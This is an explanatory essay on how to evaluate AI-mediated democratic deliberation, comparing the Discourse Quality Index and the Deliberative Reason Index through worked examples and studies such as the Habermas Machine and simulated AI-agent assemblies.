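The Habermas Machine study assessed the argument in the text using participants' quality ratings and outside raters' judgments. Participants never addressed one another, so there was no exchange of reasons to score. They gave reasons in their opinions and critiques, but Tessler and colleagues analysed which way those texts leaned, not how well participants had justified their views.

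In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, several of the same researchers write that the original design "deliberately bracketed" deliberative quality and prioritized aggregating opinions fairly over evaluating their substance. A mediator designed this way has no step at which Ben would learn the truth about schools. The researchers suggest remedies, such as an AI that answers factual questions from vetted sources, or notes in which participants challenge one another's claims. They also warn that such help could silence minority viewpoints or lead people to predetermined conclusions.

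Collective Constitutional AI recorded votes without reasons. Among OpenAI's grant projects, Collective Dialogues showed its final voters popular reasons for and against the policy, but its support figures don't measure whether anyone's reasoning improved. Democratic Fine-Tuning's value cards come closest to recording what people base their choices on, but participants did not also rank policies, so there were no conclusions to compare the cards with.

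Political scientists have developed ways to score what people say to each other and to compare what people believe with what they want done. These projects mostly left both out.

### Scoring a discussion

Steenbergen and colleagues published the Discourse Quality Index in 2003 for parliamentary debates. They based it on Habermas's theory of how people should argue. Coders read a transcript and score each relevant contribution on participation, the level and content of its justifications, respect, and constructive politics (attempts to find agreement). *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, a 2026 experiment, adapted the index for online chat. Its version has seven dimensions because it divides respect into three parts and replaces participation with engagement.

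Suppose Ewa says that sixteen-year-olds will vote as their parents tell them. Ana replies, "That's a good point about parents, Ewa. But people who work at sixteen pay tax, and anyone who pays tax should have a say in how it is spent. So let's lower the age and have pupils vote at school." The table shows how a coder might score Ana's reply with the chat version.

| Dimension | Scale | Ana's score | Why |
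|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0–1 | 1 | She responds to Ewa |
| Level of justification | 0–3 | 2 | She gives one complete link between a reason and her demand |
| Content of justification | 0–2 | 1 | She doesn't explicitly appeal to a group's interests or the common good |
| Respect for groups | 0–2 | 1 | She says nothing good or bad about the people affected |
| Respect for others' demands | 0–2 | 1 | She says nothing good or bad about keeping the age at 18 |
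| Respect for counterarguments | 0–3 | 3 | She praises Ewa's point |
| Constructive politics | 0–2 | 2 | She offers a compromise on the question under discussion |

Ana's total is 11. A bare "I'm against it" would get about 3, all of it from neutral marks on content and respect.

The index scores the form of a reason, regardless of whether it is true. If Ben wrote that sixteen-year-olds know enough to vote because every school teaches politics, he would get the same 2 for justification as Ana. He would have fully linked a reason to a demand, and coders do not have to check the facts.

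The index also fits poorly where participants never address each other. In the Habermas Machine, a participant writes her opinion before she has read anyone else's. Her engagement score would be 0 however carefully she argued, and she could earn points for counterarguments only by raising some herself. When she later writes a critique, she responds to a machine's draft, not another person's proposal. Evaluators could still score the level of justification in opinions and critiques, but a low total would mostly reflect the rules of the process. The same applies to Polis, where people can vote on a statement but can't reply to it.

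### Seven minutes of reflection before a discussion

The 2026 experiment used the index to test whether AI can help people argue better without making their arguments for them. The researchers assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute activities: talking to a chatbot, answering similar questions in writing, or watching an unrelated video. They instructed the chatbot not to take sides and to help users state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. Participants then discussed a policy by text for ten minutes in groups of three, with no AI present. The policies were work requirements for Medicaid, live facial recognition by the police, and an end to federal funding for public broadcasters.

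Discussions scored an average of 0.31 standard deviations higher on the index after the chatbot conversations than after the video (d = 0.31), so about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the typical video group. The gain was 0.23 points per message, equivalent to about one message in four moving up a point on a single dimension. Written reflection alone made no detectable difference.

The benefit appeared in groups that contained both supporters and opponents of the policy (d = 0.38) and was close to zero in groups where everyone leaned the same way. Among the individual dimensions, the clearest gains over the video groups were in justification, attempts at consensus and respect for counterarguments, though none was statistically significant by itself.

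People who talked to the chatbot did not change their opinions more overall. On a seven-point scale, people moved by an average of 0.73 points after talking to the chatbot, 0.76 after written reflection and 0.79 after the video, and these differences could easily be due to chance. But the chatbot group changed more during the seven minutes and less during the discussion. An evaluator who measured only how far people moved would have missed that the discussions improved by the index's standards.

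The same language model, Gemma 4, acted as the chatbot and scored the discussions, which is a weakness because its scores could favour a style of argument that it had encouraged. The researchers rescored the messages with a second Google model, and the two models' scores for whole groups correlated at 0.88. They also asked people to score 108 messages. The human and AI totals correlated at 0.70, which supports the general ranking of messages, but both could still be biased in favour of polished writing.

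The experiment also didn't measure whether people's conclusions fitted their beliefs. Participants rated how much they agreed with one policy and how well they understood it, but didn't rate a range of considerations.

### Agreeing on what matters

In *The Ends of Deliberation*, Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) proposed meta-consensus as an aim for discussion other than full agreement. Meta-consensus is a shared understanding of how considerations bear on the options. People who have it can still disagree about what to do, but they may accept one another's values as legitimate, accept one another's factual beliefs as credible, or agree on which options deserve discussion.

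Ana and Chloe, for instance, might never agree about votes at 16, but both could recognise that the answer depends on how much weight one gives to working teenagers' interests and on how independent young voters would be. Each could then explain why the other votes as she does. Researchers can measure this kind of shared understanding, which is a more precise version of the "settled disagreement" that Tessler and colleagues believe a group statement can express.

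In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024) use the Deliberative Reason Index to assess whether participants' reasons improved. Before and after a discussion, each participant privately sorts 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree". These statements, called considerations, cover facts, values and personal experience. Participants also rank a set of policy options, usually fewer than ten.

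The researchers then calculate two correlations for every pair of participants, one for their considerations and one for their preferences. A correlation of 1 means that two people put the items in the same order, 0 means that their orders are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. If a group shares an understanding of the issue, the two correlations should be close for each pair, because people should agree about policy about as much as they agree about the considerations.

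Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, writes the index in a form equivalent to this:

Deliberative Reason Index = 1 − 2 × (average over all pairs of |consideration correlation − preference correlation|)

Niemeyer and colleagues treat each pair as a point on a graph and measure its distance from the diagonal line where the two correlations are equal. That distance is the gap in the formula divided by the square root of two, so both versions use the same gap.

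### Two groups of three

Suppose Ana, Ben and Dev all rank the options in the same order: lower the age now, lower it once schools teach politics, keep it at 18. They answer four statements like this:

| Statement | Ana | Ben | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who pay tax should have a vote | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| Politicians neglect the young | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| Voting early builds a lasting habit | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
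| Parents would control their children's votes | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree |

Any two members give the same answer to two statements and opposite answers to the other two, so their consideration correlation is 0. The group is unanimous, so their preference correlation is 1. Every pair therefore has a gap of 1, and the index is 1 − 2 × 1 = −1, which reflects the members' lack of a common rationale.

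In another group, Ana and Ben agree with the first three statements and reject the one about parents. Chloe gives the opposite answers and ranks the options in the opposite order. The correlation between Ana and Ben is 1 on both considerations and preferences, and the correlation between Chloe and each of them is −1 on both. All the gaps are 0, so the index is 1, the highest possible score. The first group scores 100 points on the group agreement index used in the Habermas Machine study, and the second scores only about 33.

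Flechtner states that the index lies between −1 and 1. The upper limit is right, but the formula can produce scores below −1. If three people have identical considerations but rank three options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, each pair of people has a preference correlation of −0.5, so every gap is 1.5 and the index is −2. For two people with identical considerations but opposite rankings, the index is −3.

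Such scores should be rare in practice, because the average gap has to exceed 1. Niemeyer and colleagues describe a strongly negative score as a hypothetical extreme. A random pattern would produce a score of about 0. The software package *deliberr*, described by Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2026), has an "original" and an "adjusted" version of the formula and uses the adjusted one by default, so studies need to report which version they used before their scores can be compared.

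### What raised the index in human groups

One of the discussions Niemeyer and colleagues analysed was about a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. Twelve citizens rated statements such as "There is no reason to believe that the Daintree Rainforest is under threat", and ranked five options, from closing the road to paving it. Their score rose from −0.07 to 0.49, which by the formula above means that the average gap between two people's correlations fell from about 0.54 to 0.26.

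Before they met, the citizens agreed about the considerations much more than their preferences suggested. The researchers blame misleading claims by both environmental and development interests, which had divided people with similar views. During the discussion, the citizens' preferences moved closer to the considerations they already shared.

The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums in the study. It didn't rise in a Swedish control group that only filled in the survey twice, so repeating the questions is probably not enough to raise it. Conformity is also an unlikely cause. If people adopted the group's preferred option, their preferences would become more alike without a matching change in their considerations, and the index would usually fall. Participants also answered in private, so they gained nothing socially by conforming. Information is harder to rule out because it can also raise the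 index, and the researchers found it difficult to separate its effect from that of discussion.

The forums with the largest gains had spent time on group building, in which participants agreed on their own rules before the discussion began. This helped most when the issue was complex. Without group building, having a direct influence on policy may have made reasoning worse on complex issues, although many people expect such influence to make participants take the task more seriously. The forums differed in many ways, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. They are still relevant to tools that keep participants apart, such as the Habermas Machine, whose users never meet their group and so can't agree on rules together.

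### AI agents that discuss well

Flechtner applied measures of discourse, reasoning and diversity to groups made up entirely of AI agents. In each of 1,980 runs, five agents answered a survey from a real citizens' assembly twice. In 1,320 of the runs, they discussed the topic between the two surveys; the other 660 had no discussion, for comparison. The study covered 12 topics and 11 configurations of models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

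The table compares the AI groups with people. The AI figures are for groups instructed to follow the norms of good deliberation, except for discourse quality, which covers all the AI discussions. AQuA, a program that automates scoring on the Discourse Quality Index, produced the discourse scores.

| Measure | People | AI groups |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse quality, from 0 to 4 | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Change in the Deliberative Reason Index | +0.099 | +0.029 |
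| Diversity of answers before discussion | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in diversity | −1.2 | +0.3 |

The agents wrote respectful, well-justified messages, about as good as those from a European deliberative poll. But the Deliberative Reason Index rose by less than a third as much as it had in the human assemblies. It rose most on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia (0.24) and fell on contested topics such as Swiss healthcare reform and begging in Uppsala. The agents also started with about a third as much diversity as human groups. According to Flechtner, they rarely defended incompatible positions and mostly elaborated on different parts of a view they already shared.

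The size of the difference in reasoning is uncertain. With only 12 topics, the likely range is 0.026 to 0.196 for the human gain and just below zero to 0.076 for the AI gain, so the two overlap. The set-up also partly explains the AI groups' low diversity. Most consisted of five copies of one model with identical instructions, and Flechtner set the models to always choose the most likely next word. Groups that mixed models from different companies were more diverse, at about 9.5, but still far below the human level.

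In a further 60 runs, Flechtner gave the agents different personas based on real survey answers. This raised their diversity to 27.7, well above the human level, but produced no significant gain on the index. The agents moved closer together on considerations but hardly at all on preferences. People in the assemblies had moved closer together on both, and more on preferences. Flechtner infers that the agents adjusted their considerations to fit their preferences, whereas people did the reverse. This is reasonable, but a small pilot with three topics can't establish it.

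No humans deliberated in these runs, so the runs do not show what happened to the reasoning of the Habermas Machine's participants. They are more useful as a test of the instruments, because they show that a transcript can match human discourse scores while the participants' considerations and conclusions fit together hardly any better than before. An evaluator with only the transcripts would have missed this.

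Flechtner also argues directly against the Habermas Machine. One argument, which doesn't depend on the AI runs, is that high rankings can't show whether participants worked through their differences or the machine found wording that everyone could accept. Flechtner doesn't call the published result wrong, and suggests that an index of this kind could help distinguish the two explanations. A weaker argument doubts that language models can predict people's rankings, because off-the-shelf models struggle to produce coherent rankings of their own. Tessler and colleagues tested this much more directly by training their reward model on thousands of real rankings and then having new participants rank the results.

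### Who chooses the statements

Somebody has to choose the 20 to 40 statements used in the Deliberative Reason Index, and the index can't register a reason that isn't among them. Flechtner nevertheless describes it as requiring no outside judgment about which considerations matter. Suppose the list contains nothing about parents. Ewa agrees with Ana on every listed statement but ranks the options in the opposite order because she worries about parental pressure. Their gap is 2, the largest possible, which lowers the group's score even if Ewa's reasoning is faultless.

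Researchers usually gather the statements from long interviews and media coverage, which takes a great deal of work and limits how many sources they can use. Flechtner (2025), in *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, a master's thesis, tried to automate this for a Swiss citizens' assembly on healthcare costs. The method has four steps:

1. Collect a large number of news articles on the topic and turn them into embeddings.
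2. Sort the articles into categories, such as hospital planning or health insurance, by comparing them with short "anchor statements" for each category.
3. Give the most relevant articles to a language model, which writes candidate considerations and policy options.
4. Have people assess the candidates and make the final selection.

Flechtner also ran the method on food policy and compared the results with a survey that people had written for a Swiss assembly in 2022.

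An automated survey takes less work and can draw on many more sources than a few researchers could read, but someone still picks the newspapers, the categories and the final list, and a language model words the candidates. News articles are also an imperfect substitute for public debate. Many people may share a worry like Ewa's that newspapers rarely mention, and the language model may omit it even when it does appear. Showing the list to people who hold minority views and asking them what is missing would be an easy safeguard.

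### Coders, chance and pass marks

The Discourse Quality Index avoids a fixed list of considerations but depends more on the judgment of the coder who scores the transcript. A generous coder could count Ana's reply about voting at school as a second complete justification, since it answers the worry about parents, and give her a 3 instead of a 2. Another might read the sentence about tax as an appeal to one group's interests and lower her content score to 0.

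In the human check of the 2026 reflection experiment, the human and AI total scores for a message were identical only about 15% of the time. Their scores for respect for groups had a correlation of just 0.05. This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it appears, because most messages mention no group and get the same neutral mark, which leaves little variation to correlate. Still, a reported improvement in respect for groups would need separate confirmation from human coders.

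Even a reliable score needs a point of comparison. Bächtiger and Lindell write in *"Benchmarking" Deliberative Quality across Sites* that research has not established threshold values for high and low quality, and they use a best-practice case as a yardstick instead. An evaluation with a control group, like the reflection experiment, does not need these thresholds, because it only tests whether one process scored higher than another.

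Chance is a bigger problem for the Deliberative Reason Index. People who answer at random have correlations near 0 on both considerations and preferences, so the gaps between these correlations can be small. With 30 statements, the formula above would give random answers an average score of about 0.1 if there are five options and about 0.35 if there are nine, because longer rankings produce fewer large correlations by accident. Niemeyer and colleagues therefore warn that scores are strictly comparable only within the same survey. Kreia Umbelino and Veri's software can test an observed score against thousands of random reshufflings of the answers, which shows how often chance alone would produce a score at least as high.

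### Is consistency good reasoning?

A group can be consistent and wrong. If everyone adopted Ben's belief about schools and favoured votes at 16 because of it, the index could rise to 1. Niemeyer and colleagues reply that good deliberation brings in all the relevant considerations, which should help eliminate coherent but indefensible positions, such as conspiracy theories. This is plausible when experts give evidence or a participant knows the facts, but less so when people write alone for five minutes and nobody corrects them.

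People who reason well can also look inconsistent. Ana and Chloe might both believe that working teenagers deserve a say and that parents would influence their votes, but reach opposite conclusions because they weigh these points differently. If Ana's ratings of the two statements match Chloe's, the index treats them as sharing a view of the issue but disagreeing on the conclusion, which lowers the score. Sorting statements against one another helps, because people can place what matters most to them at the top of the scale. But someone can still agree strongly with a statement without giving it much weight in their decision.

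A rising score is also ambiguous. The gap between two people closes if they revise their preferences in light of their beliefs, but also if they adopt beliefs that suit their existing preferences, which most people would call rationalisation. Evaluators can partly separate the two by reporting how much agreement on considerations and agreement on preferences each changed, as Flechtner did for the persona runs.

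The Deliberative Reason Index would nevertheless suit the Habermas Machine better than the Discourse Quality Index, because it needs no conversation. Researchers could take the statements from the opinions of earlier participants, who wrote thousands of reasons in their own words. New participants would rate the statements and rank several options before and after using the machine. A comparison group would read one another's opinions without a mediator. A group of five contains only ten pairs, so the study would need many groups, as the original did. The survey should also include some factual questions, such as whether every school teaches politics, because neither index can detect whether Ben has corrected his mistake.
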